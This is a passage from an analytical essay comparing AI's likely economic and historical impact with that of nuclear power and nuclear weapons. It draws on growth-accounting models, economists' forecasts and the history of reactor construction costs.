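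Ding and Dafoe think that AI is much more like electricity than like nuclear weapons, and that scholars who treat it as a new weapon are looking for the wrong effects. Armies and navies used electricity to power searchlights, telegraphs and radios, to fire a ship's guns together, and to intercept enemy messages. None of these uses had an effect like that of the atomic bomb, but together they changed how countries fought. Electricity also made factories more productive, and those factories supplied the armies. Ding and Dafoe similarly expect AI's uses in logistics, intelligence, communications and cyber operations to matter more in total than autonomous weapons, and they expect AI to have a further effect through industry.

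Ding and Dafoe also expect the largest effects to take decades. Factories had electric generators in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing came only in the 1920s. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio properly, because senior officers did not want people on shore giving them orders. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not come until the 2050s. This forecast is weak because it is based on a single historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge some evidence that new technologies now raise productivity sooner.

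Ding and Dafoe conclude that countries with a large supply of ordinary AI engineers will gain more from AI than those with a few brilliant researchers. Their example is Russia before the First World War, which had some submarines as good as any foreign ones but a weak electrical industry that depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. A navy can run submarines with a fairly small group of specialists, but an army that wants to use electricity everywhere needs people everywhere who understand it. Nuclear weapons are different in this respect, since North Korea has built them with a very weak civilian economy.

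Other scholars expect AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, because companies develop most of it and commercial products spread quickly. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a technology is much easier than using it well throughout an army. The Russian case supports them, though software, which can be downloaded, is easier for a country to acquire than an electrical industry was for Russia.

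Whichever side is right, being general-purpose does not establish how much a technology matters. Steam power was a general-purpose technology, yet it added at most 0.38 percentage points a year to British growth. Nuclear weapons have dominated relations between the great powers for eighty years without being general-purpose. That AI has many uses and nuclear weapons have few is therefore a poor reason to think that AI will matter more, let alone ten times more.

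### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine breadth with size. They start from changes that are "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group has the means to undo them. (How long the effects last, and what they do to the distant future, is a separate criterion.) Irreversibility alone is not enough to make something important. The QWERTY keyboard has kept its layout since the nineteenth century, and the world would be much the same with another one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how many parts of life a change affects and how extreme it is, which gives them three levels:

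| Level | Kind of change | Historical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one domain | Nuclear weapons and war |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to transform measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

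Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs at the highest of these levels, but even AI at the middle level would rank above nuclear weapons.

Nuclear power is harder to place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that its effects were confined to a few areas such as infrastructure, which suggests the lowest level. It may not reach even that level, because the change was reversible in at least one large country. Germany closed all its reactors and still has electricity. However, the knowledge of how to build reactors can't be erased.

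Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguishes general-purpose technologies from "revolutionary" ones. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually change economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. AI could also be revolutionary if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains. The closest historical parallels would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Garfinkel's condition is useful because it identifies what would have to happen for AI to matter more than electricity did.

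The three levels are not entirely fair to nuclear weapons, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by what an AI system could do but place nuclear weapons by what they have done so far. A nuclear war could destroy trade, medicine and government across much of the world, an effect both broad and extreme. Nuclear weapons may therefore belong at the highest level if we judge both technologies by their potential. Today's AI would rank much lower than the AI people imagine if we judged both by their record.

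The comparison also depends on what counts as one technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that no single invention clearly caused the industrial revolution, and that AI may be a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. Comparing a cluster with a single invention favors the cluster, so it would be more even-handed to compare all of AI with all of nuclear technology, including radiotherapy and medical scans, or reactors with one application of AI.

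### Human welfare

None of these criteria measures what most people care about, which is whether human lives get better or worse. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal research project by Muehlhauser, charts six measures going back about three thousand years: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people not in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies.

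All six measures rose sharply after about 1800. Before then, average world life expectancy may have varied by about five years. By 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. Average income, adjusted for prices, had stayed between $90 and $200 a year since ancient times, and reached about $6,500 in 2000. The early figures are partly guesswork, and the estimates of energy use and war-making cover only the leading societies of East and West. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or on the quality of people's relationships. He also says it is quite plausibly wrong to treat the industrial revolution as the main cause of all this improvement.

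Nuclear power's effect on life expectancy is fairly easy to estimate. Kharecha and Hansen's 1.84 million avoided deaths come to about 47,000 a year, or roughly one for every thousand deaths worldwide. If each of those people would otherwise have died ten years early, nuclear power raised average life expectancy by about a hundredth of a year, or three to four days. To matter ten times as much on this measure, AI would have to add only about five weeks, a small gain for a technology that might speed up medical research. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, as an example of a benefit that is small compared with that of the industrial revolution.

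Nuclear weapons greatly increase the capacity to make war, which counts as an improvement in human welfare on Muehlhauser's charts. He chose this measure because it usually tracks more useful abilities, since a society that can send bombs around the world in hours can also send goods and people. The measure is reasonable for studying three thousand years of history, but it would be perverse to judge the bomb by it. Nuclear weapons have had no visible effect on the other measures. The atomic bombs of 1945 killed less than 0.01% of the world's population. Muehlhauser estimates that the whole of the Second World War killed about 2.9%, and even that left only a small kink in the curve of world population.

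These charts cannot show disasters that deterrence prevented or disasters still to come. Muehlhauser guesses that he would begin to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if an event killed 15% of the world's population, or about 1.1 billion people in 2017. He calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. No event in recorded history has killed so large a share within three decades, but a large nuclear war might. He thinks that AI able to do most human work would very probably have a vastly greater effect than a cure for cancer, and that preventing a large nuclear war would too, but he does not say which of the two would have the greater effect.

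### Where the ranking changes

The table shows where each technology stands on each criterion and what kind of evidence supports this. "Calculated" means the result combines data with assumed costs or other simplifications.

| Criterion | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social savings | Up to about 0.3% of world output a year (calculated) | No equivalent alternative to price | Possibly very large, but easy to exaggerate (conjecture) |
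| Contribution to growth | About 0.01 points a year, even with rapid expansion (calculated) | Not meaningful | Early figures are a poor guide to the eventual size (conjecture) |
| General-purpose test | Fails (judgement from history) | Fail (judgement from history) | Probably passes (judgement from early evidence) |
| Level of transformation | Narrow at most (judgement from history) | Narrow so far (judgement from history); radical after a large war (conjecture) | Anything from narrow to radical (conjecture) |
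| Human welfare | Three to four extra days of life (calculated) | Little visible effect so far (measured); possibly catastrophic (conjecture) | Comparable to the industrial revolution if it replaces most labour (conjecture) |

AI that became about as useful as electricity would rank above nuclear power on every criterion. Nuclear power's figures are small enough that AI could quite plausibly exceed several of them tenfold, although nobody has yet measured AI on these criteria.

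The rank of nuclear weapons varies much more from one criterion to another. They rank below nuclear power on the economic criteria, because they produce almost nothing that people buy, and above it on the levels of transformation. Whether they rank above AI depends mainly on whether we include a nuclear war, which has not happened. If we leave it out, AI on the scale of electricity ranks higher on breadth, growth and probably welfare. If we include it, the result depends on how likely such a war is and how many people it would kill, and we must also include AI's own potential for catastrophe.

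Respondents using Silver's scale give a single rating for a technology's impact on society, so each has to decide how much weight to give money, lives, breadth and danger. Two people could agree about every entry in the table and still rank AI and nuclear weapons in opposite orders.

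## Why might AI's economic effect be ten times larger?

The main economic reason to expect AI to matter more than nuclear power, perhaps by a factor of ten, is that modern economies spend far more on labor than on energy. AI could do part of that labor, whereas nuclear power can make energy cheaper or cleaner. The argument does not apply to nuclear weapons, whose effects the economic criteria cannot measure.

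### Labour and energy as shares of spending

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that puts numbers on this idea. In simplified form:

growth in output = cost share of the input × growth in the input's productivity

An input's cost share is the fraction of an economy's spending that goes to it. Suppose a country spends $7 of every $100 on energy and finds a way to get the same energy for 10% less. It saves 70 cents of every $100, which it can use to produce other things, so its output rises by about 0.7%.

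Energy's share varies with the oil price, but 7% is a reasonable middle figure for a rich country. Korinek and colleagues use the conventional American figure of 60% for labour. A 10% saving on labour therefore raises output by about 6%, nearly nine times as much as the same saving on energy.

This factor of nine assumes that AI can affect every kind of work, including work that would need capable robots. Korinek and colleagues class about 62% of American workers as cognitive, meaning managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. If these people earn average wages, their work accounts for about 37% of national income, and counting only that work reduces the factor to about five.

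But the calculation also overstates nuclear power's effect, because it counts all the world's energy as nuclear, but reactors supply only about 4% of it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Americans now spend a little under 2% of national income on electricity, so even free electricity would save them little more than that.

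### Does energy matter more than its cost share suggests?

Many historians would object that the cost share badly understates what energy has done. E. A. Wrigley argued in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that before coal, land limited production because it had to grow both wood for heat and food for workers and horses. By 1850, replacing the coal that England and Wales burned would have taken a forest larger than the two countries combined. On this view, we spend little on energy because we have plenty of it, and the small share is no guide to what would happen if we ran short.

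The mathematics supports the historians. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use one input in place of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of energy makes people cut their relative use of it by only about 5%. If energy's share is 7% and the supply of everything else stays fixed, then:

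output = 1 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 ÷ E)

Here E is the energy supply compared with today's, and output is also measured relative to today.

| Energy supply | Change in output |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited | +7.5% |
| Twice today's | +3.6% |
| Half of today's | −6.5% |
| A tenth of today's | −39% |

Losing most of our energy would be a disaster, while unlimited energy would be only a modest improvement. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimated in 2019 that this kind of asymmetry roughly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

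However, this argument concerns energy as a whole, especially coal. Reactors arrived when fossil fuel was already plentiful, so other plants could have produced most of their electricity. Nuclear power would matter much more in a world that had given up fossil fuels and could not get enough energy from wind, solar and hydropower. The same formula also implies that labour matters more than its cost share suggests. Under it, output would fall by 84% if labour fell to a tenth of today's level and no machines replaced it.

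### Bottlenecks

The formula also limits what AI could add. Imagine a journey on which every mile takes a minute. If half of the miles suddenly take no time at all, the traveller still needs half as long as before, so the average speed only doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves in the same way:

output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the share of tasks that become free, and the labour and equipment used on every other task stay the same. If AI makes half of all tasks free, output doubles, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. Making energy free, with s at 0.07, adds about 7.5% to output, as in the table.

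Economists call the tasks that still limit production "bottlenecks" or "weak links", and often use computers as an example. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk on this research, reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%.

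The elasticity determines how tight the bottlenecks are, but nobody knows its value well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to one study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below one to above one. The choice of value greatly changes the estimated effect of AI. In 2025, Matthew Barnett calculated what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce a thousandfold, with remote work making up about 34% of tasks. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, output rises 300-fold at an elasticity of 10 but only 1.5 to 3 times at 0.5. The low end of that range matches the simple formula, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.34) is about 1.5.

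Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt the most extravagant forecasts, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will matter more than nuclear power, because they also limit the benefits of cheap energy. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making half of all tasks free adds thirteen times as much output as making energy free. Making all labour free raises output by 150%, which is twenty times the gain from free energy, compared with nine times under Hulten's theorem.

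The formula also probably understates AI's effect, because it leaves out any other work done by people whose current work AI does for free. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would have twice as many workers, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. Some would take years to find other work and some never would, so output would probably rise to between two and four times its original level.

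### Why automation has not made growth faster so far

All of this describes a single rise in the level of output. AI would have a much larger effect if it made the economy grow faster year after year. A simple model by Joseph Zeira, which Aghion, Jones and Jones set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, shows how it might:

growth in output per worker = g ÷ (1 − α)

Growth is g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of general technological progress and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth exceeds g because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce still more. If g is 1% a year, growth is about 1.7% when machines do 40% of tasks, 5% when they do 80%, and 10% when they do 90%.

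History does not fit this model. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones. Aghion and colleagues explain this with Baumol's cost disease. When machines make food or clothing much cheaper, people buy somewhat more of it but spend a smaller part of their income on it. Spending moves to work that is still slow and expensive, such as nursing, and the economy can't grow much faster than productivity in that work. In their model, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year while growth stays steady and people still earn about two-thirds of all income.

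Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied this reasoning to American data. They found that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business productivity would barely have grown between 1950 and 2023. In their model's projections, growth speeds up very slowly, and output is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They describe these results as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period.

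The 4% figure is disputed. Coey (2026) suggests in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps differ largely because economists treat weak links as a serious limit on growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, attributes the slow growth in his model almost entirely to the low elasticity, and argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once AI can do the weak-link tasks too. It predicts that AI will be more general than earlier machines, which each took over a few tasks and left many others to people.

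Anton Korinek makes a similar case in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He argues that land was the bottleneck before the industrial revolution, because population could grow until the land could feed no more people. Machines then made labour the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. AI and robots could end the scarcity of labour too, because factories can build more of them. In the scenarios where this happens, output grows more than tenfold, but wages collapse.

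Both sides can be right about different periods. Jones says in the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon AI could do nearly everything. Past automation is a poor guide to the timing if AI is more general than earlier machines.

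### Automated research

Energy does not invent anything, but AI might. If AI systems can do research, they can speed up the discovery of new technologies, including better AI. Korinek and colleagues describe the growth of ideas with a standard equation, which in words is:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

A is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research and equals 1 if there is none. The term 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Korinek and colleagues set it at 2.86, based on a study by Nicholas Bloom and others. Research spending then has to grow by 2.86% a year to keep ideas growing at 1%. In their model, American research spending grows by about 4.8% a year, which is just enough to keep ideas growing at 1.67%.

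Growth accelerates if new ideas increase research faster than they make further ideas harder to find. More precisely, suppose that a 1% rise in the stock of ideas leads to an η% rise in the amount of research. Growth then accelerates when:

λ × η > 1 − φ

While people do most of the work, η is about 1, because better ideas make the economy richer roughly in proportion and a richer economy can fund more research. That is far below 2.86, so the process fades. But if machines did all the work in both factories and laboratories, extra output would pay for more machines to do research, without the need to wait for more scientists. Growth could then accelerate even as ideas became harder to find. Jones and Tonetti note that the earlier paper by Aghion and colleagues also allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automates both goods production and research.

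Partial automation has a much smaller effect. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by almost a third by 2030, but the growth of ideas only rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. The stock of ideas ends up 0.6% larger than otherwise, because research still depends on physical tasks and its effects build up over decades. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways research could speed up automation.

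A more optimistic model by Tom Davidson and others allows runaway growth even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). But the model provides no evidence that automation will advance that fast.

Cheap nuclear electricity makes a country slightly richer, and some of that money goes to research, but a reactor cannot design its successor, as an AI system might. If automated research worked as well as its advocates hope, AI's economic effect would keep growing relative to nuclear power's, and a factor of ten would be far too low.

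### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known sceptical estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Over ten years, the gain would be about 0.7%.

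Acemoglu also used Hulten's theorem, so his estimate is small because of his inputs. Roughly, he assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, that it would cut labour costs by 27% where firms used it, and that labour made up 57% of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying these gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs. Their calculation gives about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to Jones and Tonetti. Most of the inputs are guesses about how far AI will spread and how much it will save. The formula multiplies them together, so moderate differences in each produce a very large difference in the result.

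Acemoglu's estimate also covers only ten years and leaves out automated research. He based his cost savings on trials of early chatbots, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. It is a reasonable estimate of what those systems could do, but we can infer little from it about later ones. Still, a gain of 0.7% of output is more than twice what reactors appear to save worldwide, even counting the deaths and carbon emissions they avoid.

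### What economists and forecasters expected in 2026

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast American GDP growth, first unconditionally and then under three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

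| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, no conditions | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These are medians of annual growth, and the typical economist's range under rapid progress is wide, from 1% to 7%. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes an economy about 22% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise be. Even a rapid expansion of reactors would have added only about 0.01 percentage points a year by the growth-accounting method.

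In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% if AI can outperform people at most tasks. Their unconditional forecast was lower still and close to recent growth, for which they cited slow adoption, ageing populations, government policy and possible shortages of infrastructure. Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Fewer than 4% of the experts invited took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the forecasts.

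Korinek and colleagues worked out three scenarios for 2030 instead of asking people for predictions. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published them in September 2026. Anthropic profits when people expect AI to be important, and one input comes from how people use its Claude models. But the calculation is easy to check, because the gain in productivity is close to the product of four numbers:

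gain = labour's share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work actually done with AI × gain on each piece of work

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. (The gain on each piece of work is in logarithms, where 0.45 means 57% higher productivity.)

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
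| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more equipment. In the middle scenario, the stock of buildings and machines is about 14% larger than it would be without AI. Most of the gains go to the people who own these buildings and machines. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but total income from work is only 0.5% higher, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower.

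Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the extreme one is not a forecast. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about how capable and widely used AI would be by 2030. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, very close to the middle scenario. The result reflects what the public expects, but the public has no special knowledge of how much time AI will save. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on the tasks that suit it best.

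Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use companies' spending to estimate how productive managers think AI equipment has become. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. They expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, 2022 spending was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, enough to replace what wears out and make the stock 2.7 times as large. A sensible firm would buy that much only if AI equipment had become about 2.7 times as productive, so Wachter and Wachter infer that managers believe it has.

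They put the AI sector at about 3% of the American economy before this jump, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. They then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. GDP would be about 5% higher if neither happens, 20% higher if one does, and 58% higher if both do. By comparison, they report that British income per person rose by about 70% over the eighty years from 1760 to 1840.

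The 50% chances are assumed, to represent complete uncertainty, so only the 5% figure comes from the investment data. That figure could be wrong too, because companies can be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that firms laid in the late 1990s for customers who did not come. Similarly, American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors, most of them in the 1960s and 1970s, and cancelled nearly half. Anyone who had used those orders to predict the economic effect of nuclear power would have greatly overestimated it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its two authors works at the investment firm Point72.

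### How these estimates compare with nuclear power

Under Hulten's theorem, a technology's gain in total factor productivity is the money it saves as a share of output. The social saving from nuclear power is also money saved, so the two are comparable. On the illustrative prices used earlier, reactors save about 0.05% of world output a year if the alternative is a slightly more expensive plant, or 0.28% if it is mostly coal and we count deaths and carbon. The American figures are almost the same. To matter ten times as much, AI has to save 0.5% of output on the first basis or 2.8% on the second.

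| Estimate for AI | Gain | Compared with 0.05% | Compared with 0.28% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.7% | 14 times | 2.5 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.7% | 14 times | 2.5 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.1% | about 60 times | 11 times |
| Jones and Tonetti, by 2040 | 4% | 80 times | 14 times |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further jump | 5.4% | about 110 times | 19 times |
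| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4% | about 270 times | 48 times |

The figures from Jones and Tonetti and from Wachter and Wachter are for output, which includes the effect of extra equipment, so their multiples are somewhat too high.

Every estimate, including those from people who expect little of AI, implies that AI will do more for the economy than nuclear power has done worldwide. None of the estimates in the first four rows requires transformative AI. Whether the ratio reaches ten depends as much on what we think reactors replaced as on what we think AI will do. If they replaced coal, and we count the people its smoke would have killed, the two smallest estimates fall well short of ten times nuclear power's effect. The effect is larger in France, where reactors supply so much of the electricity that the same method gives savings of about 0.2% of output on the first basis and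 1.4% on the second, the latter being twice Acemoglu's figure for AI.

AI's economic effect worldwide may already match that of nuclear power. For the middle of 2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can affect 14% of tasks, that people use it for 10% of that work, and that it raises productivity by 35% to 57% where they use it. Multiplying these in the same way gives a gain of about 0.3% of output, close to the higher figure for reactors. The estimate is rough because the 10% is a judgement based on surveys of firms, and the productivity gains come from trials and from firms that use AI unusually well.

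## Is AI spreading faster than nuclear power did?

AI is spreading faster than nuclear power did, measured by use or investment. Two-fifths of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, within two years of it reaching the mass market, while reactors took nearly thirty years to supply a tenth of the world's electricity. It is less clear that AI has raised output faster, because many people can use a technology before it makes them much more productive.

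The comparison depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942, and a reactor first supplied a public grid twelve years later, in 1954. In AI, the neural-network breakthrough came in 2012, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten years later, in November 2022. Counting from 1954 for nuclear power and 2022 for AI starts each at its first wide public use. Counting AI from the research programmes of the 1950s would make its spread much slower than nuclear power's.

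### Nuclear power from 1954 to its peak

In June 1954, a reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, became the first to supply a grid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, says in *From Obninsk Beyond* (2004) that the reactor produced enough power for about 2,000 homes. Britain connected a much larger station, Calder Hall, in 1956.

| Year | Years since Obninsk | Share of the world's electricity |
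| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 6 | under 1% |
| 1980 | 26 | 8.4% |
| 1986 | 32 | 16% |
| 1996 | 42 | 17.5% (the peak) |
| 2025 | 71 | 9% |

In the early 1970s the world's nuclear capacity was growing by about 30% a year, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power*, a 2004 speech. *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* (Juhn and Kupitz, 1996) reports that output grew by 24% a year in the 1970s, 15% in the early 1980s, 6% in the late 1980s and under 3% in the early 1990s. Percentage growth tends to fall as any industry gets larger, but the output added each year also fell, from about 140 terawatt-hours in the early 1980s to about 55 in the early 1990s.

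Outside China, the industry has since shrunk. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) counts 104 reactor start-ups and 101 closures over two decades. China had 51 of the start-ups and none of the closures, so the rest of the world closed nearly twice as many reactors as it opened.

Nuclear power could spread quickly with a determined government behind it, as it did in France. The country had about 3 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1974, roughly the output of three large reactors. After the oil shock of 1973, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced orders for another 13 gigawatts within two years. About 50 gigawatts joined the grid between 1980 and 1990, according to Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). By 2000, reactors supplied almost 80% of French electricity.

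The state utility, EDF, managed this by building copies of an American design. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers who had a clever improvement to save it for the next series, because "right now, we change nothing". French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a sample of American ones. But planners had expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, and it used 430. France ended up with too many reactors and cut its orders sharply in the 1980s. It has opened one plant in the past 25 years, after long delays, according to Our World in Data's *France opened a flurry of nuclear power plants*.

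### Why reactors became so expensive

Rising construction costs did a great deal to end the boom, and researchers disagree about what caused them.

Grubler used French government records, public only since 2000, to calculate the cost of each generation of reactors. After inflation, a kilowatt of capacity cost more than three times as much in the last generation as in the first, although running costs stayed flat. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls this "negative learning", since builders normally expect costs to fall with practice. Protesters and changing safety rules don't easily explain the increase, because French rules were stable and the public had almost no say.

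Grubler blames the size and complexity of the reactors, and EDF's gradual retreat from its policy of changing nothing. EDF moved to larger units hoping to save money, but the building sites became more complicated and the new designs had faults that took years to fix. The first six reactors took an average of 63 months each to build, and the last four, built to a new French design, took 126. EDF also spread out its last orders to keep its suppliers in work, which probably slowed construction too.

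*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used figures that the French national auditor published in 2012. It found that earlier studies had exaggerated the rise in costs, and that costs fell as France built more reactors of the same size and type. This suggests that standardisation lowered costs for as long as France kept to it.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American plants. They express the trend as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Planners commonly assume a rate between 1% and 10% for reactors. The American rate was −115%, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings would make a plant about ten times as expensive. Costs rose even within each of the four standard designs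 they examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one common reactor design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, made up 72% of the increase. According to a government database from the time, these costs came from a rush of new safety rules, design changes after building had begun, redone work and low morale. These causes are hard to separate, since a new rule can lead to a new design, which leads to rework. Eash-Gates and colleagues conclude that safety rules explain only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor.

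A wider survey, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), seems to contradict these studies. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found that costs had risen much less in most countries than in the United States. In South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants, costs had fallen steadily. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

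Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the survey used overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and incurred no interest. This leaves out much of the cost of delay. At 7% interest, spending the same sum evenly over five years adds about 19% to the bill, and over ten years about 43%. They also pointed out that the French auditor had left €10 billion of engineering and other costs out of its total, which weakens *Revisiting the cost escalation curse* too. The Korean figures come from the utility, and nobody independent has checked them.

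Both sides think that costs depend heavily on how a country organises its industry, and the 2016 survey shows costs falling in recent decades in only one of its seven countries, South Korea. The early years are also disputed. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs fell quickly until the late 1960s and that something then disrupted the industry. Koomey and colleagues had already argued, in their reply to the survey, that the early plants were too small, and some of their contracts too unusual, to show what a large modern reactor costs. The evidence favours Koomey and colleagues on costs since 1970, but it does not rule out that a country with one competent builder and one fixed design could have done much better.

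### Accidents and weak demand

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 came too late to explain the slowdown well. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, and the growth of world output had slowed considerably before Chernobyl. A plant takes five to eight years to build, so most of the reactors that opened in the late 1980s were under construction before Chernobyl.

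Accidents did make governments and utilities more cautious. Italy stopped building after a referendum, and Finland and the Netherlands shelved their plans. In the United States, the 1979 accident brought stricter rules and longer building times, which added to interest costs. But Juhn and Kupitz also list slow growth in electricity demand, cheap fossil fuels and licensing delays as factors. Demand matters a great deal for reactors because a utility has to order one years ahead and cannot build only part of it if demand turns out lower than expected.

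### AI since late 2022

By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite these figures in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that most people used AI only occasionally, so it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. This raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced 25% more than an hour without it, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how many hours people used it.

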